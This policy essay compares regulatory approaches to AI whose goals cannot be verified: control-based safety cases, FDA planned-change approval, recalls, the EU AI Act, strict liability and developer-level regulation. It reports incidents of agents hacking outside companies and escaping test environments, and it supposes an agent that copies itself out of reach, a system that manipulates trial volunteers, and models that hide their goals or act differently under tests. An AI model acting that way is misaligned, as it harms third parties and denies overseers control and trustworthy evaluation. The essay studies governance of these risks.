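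AI researchers have adapted the safety case to systems whose goals they cannot verify. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes several kinds of argument a developer could make, including that the system is incapable of causing a catastrophe, or that the controls around it would prevent one even if it tried. To support the second argument, testers can instruct a copy of the model to cause as much harm as it can and measure whether the monitoring and access limits stop it.

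This partly answers the objection about products that respond to assessment, because the developer no longer has to show that the model's goals are benign. But the testers must be confident that the copy tried as hard and as cleverly as a model pursuing its own goals would. They also need controls that keep working as the model becomes more capable. Such a safety case therefore supports using a particular model in a particular setting, and the developer must make a new one when either changes.

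### Approving changes in advance

Approval traditionally applies to a fixed product, but the maker of a learning system may want to retrain it every few months. Since December 2022, American law has allowed the FDA to approve planned changes to a medical device along with the device itself. Under FDA guidance for AI devices from December 2024, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends, sets out how it will make and test them, and assesses their risks and benefits. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

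Suppose a company sells software that detects 90% of cases of diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Its plan might allow retraining on pictures from new cameras, as long as each version still detects at least 90% of cases in a fresh set of pictures and raises no more false alarms than before. A version that met both conditions could go straight to clinics.

The FDA already regulates many medical devices that use AI. *Certified Safe* (2024), a report that urges serious consideration of approval rules for the most capable AI models, cites an FDA list of more than 800 AI-enabled devices approved by May 2024.

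Advance approval requires a narrow use and a reliable measure of success. Doctors can independently determine who has eye disease, so the company's test measures what patients need. Under a plan that accepted any version of the clinic's scheduler with a lower missed-appointment rate, the cancellations would have been approved automatically. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot would also pass such a test, because its proxy score keeps rising after the true value has begun to fall.

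The remedy is to test each change against an outcome that people want and that the system has not learned to optimise. With that addition, planned-change approval can handle products that keep learning, if they have a single use. Nobody has shown how to write such a plan for a model whose users keep finding new uses for it.

### The recall of Tesla's rolling stop

Regulators can also get a maker to remove a function that works as intended. In October 2020 Tesla sent a software update to drivers trying an early version of its "Full Self-Driving" system. The update let cars roll through junctions with stop signs on every side at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h).

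Tesla designed the rolling-stop function deliberately. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla submitted, lists seven conditions for a rolling stop. These included that the driver had switched the function on, that the car detected no relevant traffic, cyclists or pedestrians near the junction, and that every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less. If any condition was not met, the car stopped completely.

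Tesla met NHTSA on 10 and 19 January 2022 and decided on 20 January to disable the function. The recall covered 53,822 vehicles, and Tesla estimated that 100% of them had the defect, because it was in the design. Tesla knew of no crashes, injuries or warranty claims, and the report cites no federal standard that the cars had breached. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said "there were no safety issues", according to Insurance Journal (2022). The recall went ahead anyway, through a software update due to start in early February.

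The episode is good evidence that safety law can deal with a bad design decision before anyone is hurt. It also shows that software can be easier to fix than hardware. Many recalled cars are never repaired, whereas Tesla's owners only had to install an update. However, the authorities acted only after the function had been available for 15 months.

A year later, Tesla recalled all 362,758 vehicles with the "Full Self-Driving" software. According to Fortune (2023), the notice's examples of unsafe behaviour included driving straight from a turn-only lane and, once again, not coming to a complete stop. Engineers can switch off a function that has seven written conditions, but if a system has learned an unwanted tendency from data, they usually have to retrain it and then check whether the tendency is gone.

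Recall also requires that somebody notice the problem and that the maker still control the product. Anyone nearby could see a Tesla roll past a stop sign, and the car could not resist the update. A developer cannot recall a model once it has published the weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, because other people keep their copies. The Tesla case shows that regulators can act on more than malfunctions, but it did not involve a system that hides its behaviour or resists correction.

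### What drug-style approval would require

Most of these methods were developed for products with a limited range of uses. In *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024, preliminary draft), Harvard political scientist and FDA historian Daniel Carpenter considers whether governments could instead approve frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, the way the FDA approves drugs.

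He defines approval regulation as compulsory experiments combined with a veto. The regulator makes a company test a new product before selling it, then uses the results to decide whether the company may sell it. This also influences companies between decisions. A drug company makes more profit from its newest products than from its older ones, so it has a strong reason to behave well in front of the agency that will judge the next one. And because the agency sets a higher standard than the company would set for itself, the company runs more experiments than it otherwise would.

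Approval works for drugs partly because the product is a molecule, one company is responsible for it, and the agency can see which trials are under way and their results. These conditions may not hold for AI. Developers can cheaply adapt an existing model, and models may eventually build other models. Regulators would have too many products to examine properly if every variant counted as new, but dangerous variants would escape review if few did. Many organisations may also use a model that they did not build. In medicine, professional rules and lawsuits help to control how people use approved products. The EU's product liability directive or Sharkey's proposal might partly fill that role for AI.

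Carpenter's most serious objection concerns the harms themselves. In a simple insurance model, the total harm up to time *t* is

X(*t*) = Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N(*t*),

where N(*t*) is the number of harmful events so far and each Y is the cost of one event. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in two of every 10,000 patients each year, at a cost of $1 million a case. If a million people take it for a year, the expected harm is 200 cases and $200 million, which a regulator can weigh against the benefits. The calculation requires a list of possible events, a rate for each and some idea of their costs. For AI takeovers of power grids or weapons systems, nobody has data on the rates or the costs, and there may be other dangers that nobody has imagined.

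He suggests that regulators practise "speculative pathology", describing in detail harms that have not yet happened, as military planners do in war games. This would counter the habit of treating the worst event so far as the worst possible. He adds that regulators should not impose the strictest available rule just because someone can imagine a world-ending disaster.

Enforcement is difficult even for drugs. Carpenter cites a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments (31%) to carry out follow-up studies. A new AI model is potentially much easier to conceal than a clinical trial.

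Carpenter still thinks parts of the approach are worth keeping. Governments could begin by registering models and collecting reports of harm, then add tests and perhaps a veto as they learn. American drug law developed roughly this way. A 1906 law allowed officials to inspect drugs and remove them after sale, a 1938 law required review before sale, and a 1962 law added proof of effectiveness. By 1962 the agency had already developed much of its method for judging effectiveness under the 1938 law.

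Regulators might also borrow the idea of a surrogate endpoint, an early sign that stands in for the outcome people care about. Cancer researchers use tumour shrinkage, although they still argue about how well it predicts survival. For AI, Carpenter suggests measuring how easily testers can "jailbreak" a model, or get it to ignore its safeguards. He describes an algorithm that often did so in fewer than 20 attempts. This could be a useful measure of vulnerability to misuse, but a model that resists hostile users may still have a misspecified objective.

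One of Carpenter's practical worries has eased since 2024. He thought approval would be more feasible if a few large companies dominated the industry, and the leading developers are still few enough for a regulator to contact. In August 2026 the European Commission sent questions to more than 30 AI companies, according to a Reuters report carried by Dunya News, *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026). There is still no reliable way to list and count the most serious harms.

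### The EU's AI Act as product-safety law

The European Union has gone further than anyone else in applying product-safety methods to AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* sets out the law's four levels of risk. The law bans nine practices, including social scoring. The next level covers high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and assisting in surgery. Systems in the third level mainly have to meet transparency rules, and the law leaves most other AI unregulated.

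For high-risk systems, the Act follows the model behind the CE mark on toys and lifts. Before placing a system on the market, the provider must manage its risks, document its design and arrange for human oversight. It must also complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the legal requirements. Providers do this check themselves for most stand-alone uses, much as American carmakers certify their own cars. For AI in some regulated products, such as many medical devices, an independent body takes part. A substantial change requires a new assessment unless the provider planned and documented it at the start. This exception gives learning systems a route similar to the FDA's.

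The assessment depends on the purpose that the provider declares. General-purpose models have no single purpose, so legislators gave their providers separate duties. All these providers must supply information about their models, with some exceptions for open models. Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate and reduce "systemic risks", including loss of control, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. These extra duties depend on what a model can do, not on its declared use, and this partly resolves the objection that product-safety law needs a defined use. The Act does not require providers to obtain permission before release.

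The rules take effect in stages.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on the first eight prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

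The last two dates come from Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act on 27 July 2026. The stand-alone duties were due to start six days later but will now start 16 months late. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that businesses needed more time because many technical standards and assessment procedures were unfinished. The part of the Act that most resembles traditional product-safety law has therefore not yet been tried in practice.

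The amendment also narrowed the definition of "safety component", one of the main routes into the high-risk category. According to White & Case, a system that only assists users or optimises performance will not automatically qualify if its "failure or malfunction" creates no risk to health or safety. This wording fits misspecified objectives poorly, because a system can cause harm while working properly, as the clinic's scheduler did. Whether the scheduler qualified would depend largely on whether a regulator regarded its success at the wrong task as a failure.

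The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has considerable formal powers. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The maximum fine for providers of these models is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) also reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The 7% figure in the Reuters report is the maximum for prohibited practices.

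### Whether the Act is enough for autonomous agents

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, says the Act needs no update for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (June 2026), she argued that the law is technology-neutral and that its rules on generative AI and risk already apply. In September, the Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duties on advanced models run from the start of the main training run until the model is retired. Virkkunen repeated in October that the Act covers a model's whole life.

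Critics of this position accept that the duties are broad but doubt that the Commission can enforce them on agents in time. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" built around placing products on the market, and that lawyers disagree about how its powers apply to models still in testing. The question matters in practice because the Commission is investigating incidents in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

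Enforcement also depends on companies reporting their own failures. According to Soares, the Commission has admitted that OpenAI did not submit a required report about an incident in May, when its models got out of a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of a later OpenAI incident from a company blog post. Axel Voss, a German member of the Parliament, called the Commission too slow and its enforcement inadequate, according to Haberler's *AP'li Voss, AB Komisyonunun yapay zeka güvenlik risklerine yanıt veremediğini söyledi* (2026). Some members have since called for new liability rules.

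Staffing is another concern. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the new powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Carpenter notes that American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners. That comparison is unfair because there are many more banks than leading AI developers. Still, 36 people is only about one for each company the Commission questioned in August, and some of those companies have several models to examine.

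More staff and prompt reporting would deal with much of this criticism. A harder problem is that a recall removes only one model. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can say it has fixed the fault, or shut the model down and moved to another. If the same training methods produced both models, the new one may have the same wrong objective. Pandit suggests that regulators consider conditions meant to prevent a recurrence, such as cutting off internet access until the developer has fixed the problem.

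### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the broadest argument for adapting existing safety regimes. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity and the internet did. Inventors may make rapid progress, but hospitals, firms and governments take much longer to change how they work, especially where mistakes are dangerous. If they are right, people will usually have time to discover failures and revise the rules.

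One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is the medical software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed about two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the signals it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting sepsis that the doctor already suspected. Narayanan and Kapoor take such failures as a reason to expect caution in high-stakes uses. Ordinary monitoring can also expose a misleading test result like this one, since hospitals can check the tool's warnings against which patients develop sepsis.

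They apply the same reasoning to misaligned AI. They argue that an organisation would not trust a system with important decisions until it had proved reliable in less important ones, and that a system that took instructions literally enough to cause a disaster would fail long before then. They acknowledge that a system might behave well only until it gained power, but see this as an engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release. Their suggested defences include monitoring, limits on access and automatic shut-offs, all of which engineers already use elsewhere.

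This is a good answer for systems like the clinic's scheduler, whose access depends on somebody granting it, but a weaker one for an agent that can obtain access by itself. In September 2026, Google said that one of its Gemini models had gained access to three outside companies' computers during a cybersecurity test. The model had searched the internet for information and guessed login details. According to Soares, the model treated using those details as allowed by the test, so the incident is not clear evidence of a wrong objective, but the companies had never chosen to give it access.

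In a September 2025 guide to their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor clarified that "normal" does not mean trivial or predictable. Two months later, they published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances very quickly and may escape human control. Both groups agreed that alignment was unsolved and that AI should not yet control critical systems. They also agreed that a system able to replace people in nearly all kinds of work would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon.

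This brings Narayanan and Kapoor closer to Cohen, but they still disagree with him about what governments should do before anyone can build an agent capable of escaping human control. They would prepare for several possible futures by improving society's ability to withstand failures, rather than impose a ban in advance. They warn that restricting powerful AI to a few organisations would concentrate power and make those organisations single points of failure.

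## The view that stricter liability should fill the gap

Supporters of stricter liability would let companies build and sell the agents that Cohen wants to ban, but make them pay for any harm the agents cause, however careful the companies had been. This approach appeals to supporters because no official has to inspect a model's goals. A court needs to establish only that the system caused the harm and who was responsible for it. The developer, which knows the system best, has to decide beforehand whether its tests are good enough to justify the financial risk.

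### Why carelessness is hard to prove

In most American injury cases the victim must prove negligence. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024) that few victims of AI could do so, because they would have to identify a well-established precaution that the developer omitted and show that it would have prevented the injury. Suppose a developer does all the customary testing before releasing a model, and a criminal then gets around the safeguards and uses the model to run a huge internet scam. Weil thinks the developer would probably owe nothing, even if its engineers had known that the safeguards were likely to fail.

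Courts also tend to examine how someone carried out an activity, not whether it was worth doing. After a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was necessary or the car too big. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, so they would not scrutinize the decision to train and release a system with poorly understood goals. This gap is serious for misspecified objectives because no established precaution reliably prevents them. Even if the company that supplied the clinic's scheduler had followed every customary practice, 90 patients would still have lost appointments they meant to keep.

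American law already requires no proof of carelessness when the harm comes from an abnormally dangerous activity (also called ultrahazardous), one that stays seriously risky despite reasonable care. Blasting is the usual example. Even a careful crew cannot be sure where every piece of rock will land, so whoever sets off the dynamite pays for the damage.

Porcaro (2026) applies this doctrine to AI in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*. Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, wrote shortly after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He starts from developers' own statements that their models are rapidly getting better at breaking into computers and that the safeguards will always be imperfect. If so, some danger to digital infrastructure remains after every reasonable precaution, as it does with dynamite.

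Strict liability would spare judges and juries from interpreting the latest research to decide what a careful developer would have done. Porcaro suggests that a court might hold the company hosting a model and the customer using it jointly and severally liable, so the victim could collect the full damages from either. State legislatures could act without waiting for Congress, because injury law in the United States is mostly state law.

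Porcaro concedes that his case "isn't a slam-dunk". Courts have traditionally identified abnormally dangerous activities by their risk of physical harm, meaning injury and property damage, whereas an AI agent that breaks into a computer may steal only data or money. He thinks courts could extend the doctrine to cyberattacks, especially those that also cause physical damage. A legislature could remove the doubt by passing a statute that covers data theft.

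A further difficulty is that Weil's definition requires an activity to be uncommon as well as dangerous. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, whereas asking a chatbot to summarise a contract is common. The doctrine therefore fits developers better than it fits the ordinary customers whom Porcaro would also make liable.

### When the harm is larger than the company

A company cannot pay more in damages than it has, so if it could cause more harm than it can pay for, it has too little reason to prevent that harm. In a 1986 paper, the economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem.

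A firm worth $100 billion might build a system with a 1% chance of doing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm would be 1% of $10 trillion, or $100 billion. But the firm can lose at most the $100 billion it is worth, so its expected liability would be only $1 billion. If a precaution that costs $20 billion would halve the risk, society would avoid $50 billion of expected harm, but the firm would avoid only $500 million of expected liability, so it would reject the precaution.

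The table shows how the firm's incentive changes with the size of the possible harm, if the risk stays at 1%.

| Possible harm | Expected harm | Expected liability | Value to society of halving the risk | Value to the firm of halving the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.25 billion | $0.25 billion |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
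| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $1 billion | $5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $1 billion | $50 billion | $0.5 billion |

Strict liability works well for the cases in the first two rows. In the other cases, the firm has no financial reason to care how much worse the disaster could be. Weil points out that in the most extreme case, human extinction, nobody could sue.

For harms this large, strict liability may even give a weaker incentive than negligence. Under a negligence rule, a firm that took the precaution would owe nothing after an accident, provided a court recognised the precaution as one a reasonable firm should take. Taking it would then save the firm the full $1 billion of expected liability instead of half. The firm would still refuse to spend $20 billion.

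Managers may not even make this calculation. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, argues in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* that liability alone gives companies only a weak incentive to guard against extreme risks. He says the costs are so large that managers tend to avoid thinking about them.

### Charging for the disaster that did not happen

Weil proposes making companies pay for catastrophic risks before any catastrophe occurs. If an AI system causes harm that its developer can afford to compensate, and the case shows that the developer also risked a far larger harm, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk.

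Weil gives the example of an AI system running a clinical trial of a drug with severe side effects. The system cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some of them fall ill and sue. Neither the developer nor the drug company wanted this. Compensating those patients is affordable, but a system that deceives people to reach its target might have done much more damage in another setting. In Weil's view, the court should award damages for that risk too.

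Suppose that releasing a system carries a 10% chance of a payable harm and a 0.01% chance of a $1 trillion harm for which the developer could pay nothing. The expected cost of the larger harm is $100 million, and ordinary damages would leave all of it out of the developer's calculations. A court can recover the missing sum only when a payable case occurs, which happens one time in ten. It must therefore charge ten times as much, or $1 billion on top of compensation. In general,

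surcharge = *qH* / *p*,

where *q* is the chance of the unpayable harm, *H* is its cost and *p* is the chance of a payable case. If the developer could pay the first $100 billion of the larger harm, the missing cost would be $90 million and the surcharge $900 million.

In theory, this gives the developer the right incentive. Halving the catastrophic risk would halve the surcharge and save the developer $50 million in expected payments, the same amount it would save society.

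The court would have to estimate the probability and cost of a harm that never happened. If experts persuaded it that the chance of the $1 trillion harm was 0.001%, the surcharge would fall to $100 million, while at 0.1% it would be $10 billion. Ball says that nobody has good quantitative models of catastrophic AI risk, and a judge would have no better data than the regulators in Carpenter's analysis of drug-style approval. Weil acknowledges the problem and wants safety researchers to prioritize better methods of estimating these risks.

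The developer must also be able to afford the surcharge. If the firm with a 1% risk of doing $10 trillion of harm had a 10% chance of a payable case, the surcharge would be about $1 trillion, ten times what the firm is worth. The $20 billion precaution would cut the surcharge to about $500 billion, which would still bankrupt the firm, so it would still reject the precaution.

Weil says this limit depends on how many smaller cases, or "warning shots", occur for each catastrophe. If there are 1,000, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable sum, but if there are ten, the damages can cover only ten times that sum, which he thinks is unlikely to be enough for the most extreme risks. He raises the possibility that capable systems would hide their goals until they could do serious damage, which would make warning shots rare. If warning shots did turn out to be rare,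 he would consider approval rules like the FDA's as a backstop.

American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. If the patients in the drug trial received $20 million, a $1 billion surcharge would be 50 times their compensation.

### Insurance and the nuclear precedent

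Weil also discusses requiring firms to carry insurance, which would make more money available to victims. The requirement would probably be necessary, because a firm that expects bankruptcy to spare it from paying most of a loss has little reason to insure against that loss.

If the $100 billion firm had to insure the whole $10 trillion, a premium that matched the risk would be roughly $100 billion. The precaution would cut that by about half, so the firm would be willing to spend $20 billion on it. But no insurer could pay out $10 trillion. A more realistic policy might cover $400 billion beyond the firm's own $100 billion. Halving the risk would then be worth $2.5 billion to the firm, five times as much as before but far less than the precaution costs.

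Insurance also depends on measuring the risk. Weil says regulators would have to estimate the most harm each system was likely to cause, and insurers would need similar evaluations to set their prices. If a system behaved well under evaluation because it recognised the test, its developer would pay the same premium as the developer of a safe system.

In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 created a special liability scheme for nuclear accidents. Each operator carries private insurance. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all the operators contribute to a common fund, and the law caps their total liability. Ball thinks a similar collective scheme might eventually suit catastrophic AI risks, once people understand them better. Sharing the cost would give AI companies a reason to care about one another's safety, but it would weaken each company's reason to care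 about its own, since a firm that caused a disaster would pay only part of the common contribution.

Weil considers the nuclear scheme a poor model for AI. A cap on liability is reasonable if the main aim is to compensate victims, but it removes any incentive to prevent harm above the limit. Nuclear operators must also follow detailed safety rules, and engineers know how to make a reactor safe. Weil argues that no regulator could write rules that would ensure that frontier AI is safe, short of a global ban on models above some level of capability.

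### What strict liability might discourage

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product does to others but isn't paid for the benefits they receive. Suppose a model produces $10 billion of benefits, of which the developer keeps $2 billion, and does $3 billion of harm. Society is $7 billion better off. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $1 billion, so it would not release the model.

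This is one reason Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), prefers negligence as the main basis for suing AI developers. A court deciding whether a developer acted reasonably can consider benefits to other people. Weil responds to the general worry about innovation by arguing that if the benefits of AI exceed its risks, customers will pay enough to cover the developer's liability. That is plausible when the customers themselves enjoy the benefits, but less so when a model helps a university discover a treatment and most of the gain goes to patients who never paid the developer.

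Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, would also make negligence easier to prove. If a model behaved much like a person committing a serious crime or deliberate wrong, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of the developer's negligence. Victims would no longer have to work out from outside the company how the model was trained, but the developer could still defend its conduct.

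Ramakrishnan sees one problem that no change in liability rules would solve. The prospect of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new dangers, although society depends on them to find those dangers. Weil's surcharge could make this worse, because an internal memo warning of a catastrophe would become evidence for a much larger award. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability needs to be combined with regulation in advance, in which officials or independent experts check how developers investigate and reduce risks.

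Another objection is that developers cannot prevent what they cannot foresee. Abungu (2026) explains that autonomous agents are designed to act with some discretion, and that even their creators may not anticipate the results. Having to pay for unforeseen harms will not show a developer how to avoid them, but it can affect whether the developer releases an agent, how widely, and with how much access. Strict liability also doesn't require anyone to predict the exact accident. A tiger's owner pays for a bite even without having known whom the tiger would bite. However, Weil would hold developers liable only for foreseeable harms that arise from what makes the activity dangerous. After the recent hacking incidents, a break-in by an agent would probably meet that condition, but a kind of harm that nobody had imagined might not.

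Some critics argue that users should sometimes be liable instead of developers. An essay in Lawfare gives the example of a doctor who treats a patient based solely on a chatbot's analysis. The doctor is trained to judge the advice, and the tool can be useful despite its mistakes, so holding the developer liable might keep a beneficial product off the market. The argument is much weaker for a misspecified objective that the user cannot detect. According to the same essay, responsibility should depend on how well users can understand the risks.

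Ball's main concern is innovation. He says that vaccines, rocket launches and mobile-phone towers flourished with some protection from lawsuits, while software companies protected themselves by disclaiming liability in their contracts. He suggests that AI systems could negotiate a contract for each commercial use, with more generous terms for a florist than for a hospital. Developers who took part would be protected from injury suits. The contracts could provide for payments to third parties, but a company hacked by somebody else's agent would have had no say in the terms. Ball does not expect his scheme to cover catastrophes.

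Strict liability could be especially hard on developers who publish their models' weights, because they may earn nothing from each use and cannot withdraw the copies. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea*, lists the effect on open-source AI among the policy's possible drawbacks. He adds that the policy might push AI companies into their customers' markets. A developer that must pay for harm caused by other firms' use of its model may prefer to run the service itself. Weil thinks a court could plausibly hold the original developer responsible even after someone else had modified an open model. The developer would then have to account for what strangers might do with the model, and might decide not to publish it.

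### When there is nobody to sue

A lawsuit needs a defendant, and Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, notes that California knew whom to sue over the Hugging Face attack because the agents belonged to OpenAI. Lopez also imagines Lucy, an agent that moves money into a digital wallet only it controls, rents a server and copies itself there. If investigators could not trace Lucy to a developer or user, no one would pay for the harm it did.

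Lopez says that nobody has yet documented such a system, although existing technology would allow one. Registering agents might help. The Agent Name Service, a Linux Foundation project that began in November 2026, is meant to let people verify who is behind an agent, much as domain names and security certificates do for websites. But an agent that had escaped its owner's control might avoid or falsify its registration.

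Victims may be unable to recover damages even from a known defendant. Weil warns that a developer could move to a country with weaker rules and keep few assets where its victims live. Governments can often claim immunity from lawsuits, and voters may influence officials more than damages do. He also gives an example of harm too indirect for a court to attribute to the company that prompted it. A company publishes an advanced model, its rivals hurry to keep up, and one of them releases something dangerous. The victims could sue the careless rival, but they could hardly sue the company that started the race.

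### The revival of 2026

Politicians have taken up the idea despite these objections. Kahn links its growing popularity to a series of incidents in which AI agents acted outside their developers' control. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, the Republican senator Josh Hawley summed up the principle as "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The next day, he and the Democrat Chris Murphy presented a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking under civil and criminal law (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

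Criminal liability addresses a limit of damages, which only move money from one party to another. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* is sympathetic to Weil's proposal but argues that a conviction can do more, such as supporting an order to withdraw a model. That would matter for a firm rich enough to treat damages as a business expense.

California had already taken a smaller step in October 2025 with AB 316. Under this law, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the system acted autonomously. The law firm Jones Walker notes that the company can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and that the law does not create strict liability.

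After the attack on Hugging Face, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also suggested new liability rules. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Politico report that his framework would apply to companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. That threshold suits a law aimed at large harms, because it would cover frontier developers but not the supplier of the clinic's scheduler. It could also cover developers of powerful open models, which Altman has warned will bring "a coming tidal wave of cybersecurity problems". Those models compete with OpenAI's, so his proposal may serve his company's interests as well as the public's.

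In Europe, the argument is about whether to revive a law that the European Commission abandoned. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a history of the proposal, explains that the Parliament asked in 2020 for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI. In September 2022, the Commission proposed a milder AI Liability Directive. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and presume that an AI system had caused the damage unless the defendant showed otherwise.

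In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the draft directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", and it confirmed the decision that July, as Euronews (2025) reported. The withdrawal became official in October. A study that the Parliament published in July 2025 concluded that neither the draft nor the revised product liability directive was adequate for high-risk AI. It called for a dedicated strict-liability regime, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems*.

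The dispute resurfaced when the Parliament debated global AI rules on 22 October 2026. According to Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, said that the Commission had supported the directive but that national governments were reluctant. He pointed out that the AI Act and the revised product liability directive already cover some of the same issues. Brando Benifei had objected in an earlier interview that the Act's fines may punish a company without compensating its victims.

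The debate split the parties that support the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, said that Socialists and Greens demanding more regulation seemed to live on a different planet while European developers were falling behind. But the centre-right is not united. Axel Voss, a German conservative who wrote the Parliament's 2020 request for strict liability, proposed an international inspection regime that would include liability requirements.

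Reviving the old directive would make claims easier to prove, but it would not by itself make developers liable regardless of how careful they had been. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants to go further, with a liability act for AI that also covers testing and development. She told the Parliament that people call an exploding phone charger "cheap, dangerous junk" and make its manufacturer pay. Such an act could cover damage an agent did during testing, for which its developer might otherwise rely on the product liability directive's exemption for products not yet on the market.

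## The view that developers should be regulated instead of products

Some writers on AI policy want the law to cover AI developers and everything they do with their models, whether or not they sell anything. Van Sparrentak's exploding charger was a finished product that a company sold, but an AI developer may keep its most capable model for its own use, change it every few weeks, or run hundreds of copies together.

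### Leicht's case against product rules

Anton Leicht argues in *AI Is Not A Product* that product rules address harms one use at a time, with no way to weigh them against benefits in other uses. A model that makes an excellent tutor for children may also be useful to criminals, and its developer cannot easily remove one ability and keep the other. Fraud officials will want to limit its use for fraud, and biosecurity experts will want to limit what it can explain about pathogens. Nobody is responsible for deciding whether the combined limits prevent enough harm to justify the benefits lost. Drug regulators do weigh benefits against harms, but they do so for a medicine with a stated use.

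Leicht also expects autonomous agents to disrupt how product law assigns responsibility. Normally the developer is responsible for harm from a product used as advertised, and the user is responsible for harm from misuse. But an agent may work for many people at once, or follow instructions so vague that nobody could fairly attribute its actions to the person who gave them.

Other harms build up across society. Leicht's example is the disputed link between smartphones and teenagers' mental health. If phones did harm teenagers' mental health, no review of a single phone or app would have revealed it, because the harm came from millions of teenagers using many products. Similarly, if every clinic in a city used the scheduler that cancels risky bookings, someone with a poor attendance record might be unable to see a doctor anywhere.

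He adds that product rules do not cover models that a developer uses internally, although losing control of such a model is among the risks that worry him most. The EU's AI Act is a partial exception, since the Commission says the Act's duties on advanced models begin with training.

The points about autonomy and internal use matter most for misspecified objectives. The point about trade-offs would also apply to a system with good goals, and it is partly an argument for lighter regulation. Leicht accepts this, and would tolerate some scams, lost jobs and easier crimes in return for rules on what goes into AI, including the companies that build it and the computing power they use.

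### Covering the company

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) is the main proposal for regulating developers. Under their approach, whether the law covers a company would depend on the company's characteristics. Their sample statute applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms are building frontier systems.

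A covered company might have to report regularly on whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it was training, storing or using, and how it had looked for them. It would also report any big decision likely to greatly increase capability or risk. Regulators would not have to decide whether a modified model counted as a new one. A stricter law could require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for the riskiest decisions. The strictest version would resemble nuclear regulation, with licences and continuous inspection. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not choose between these versions.

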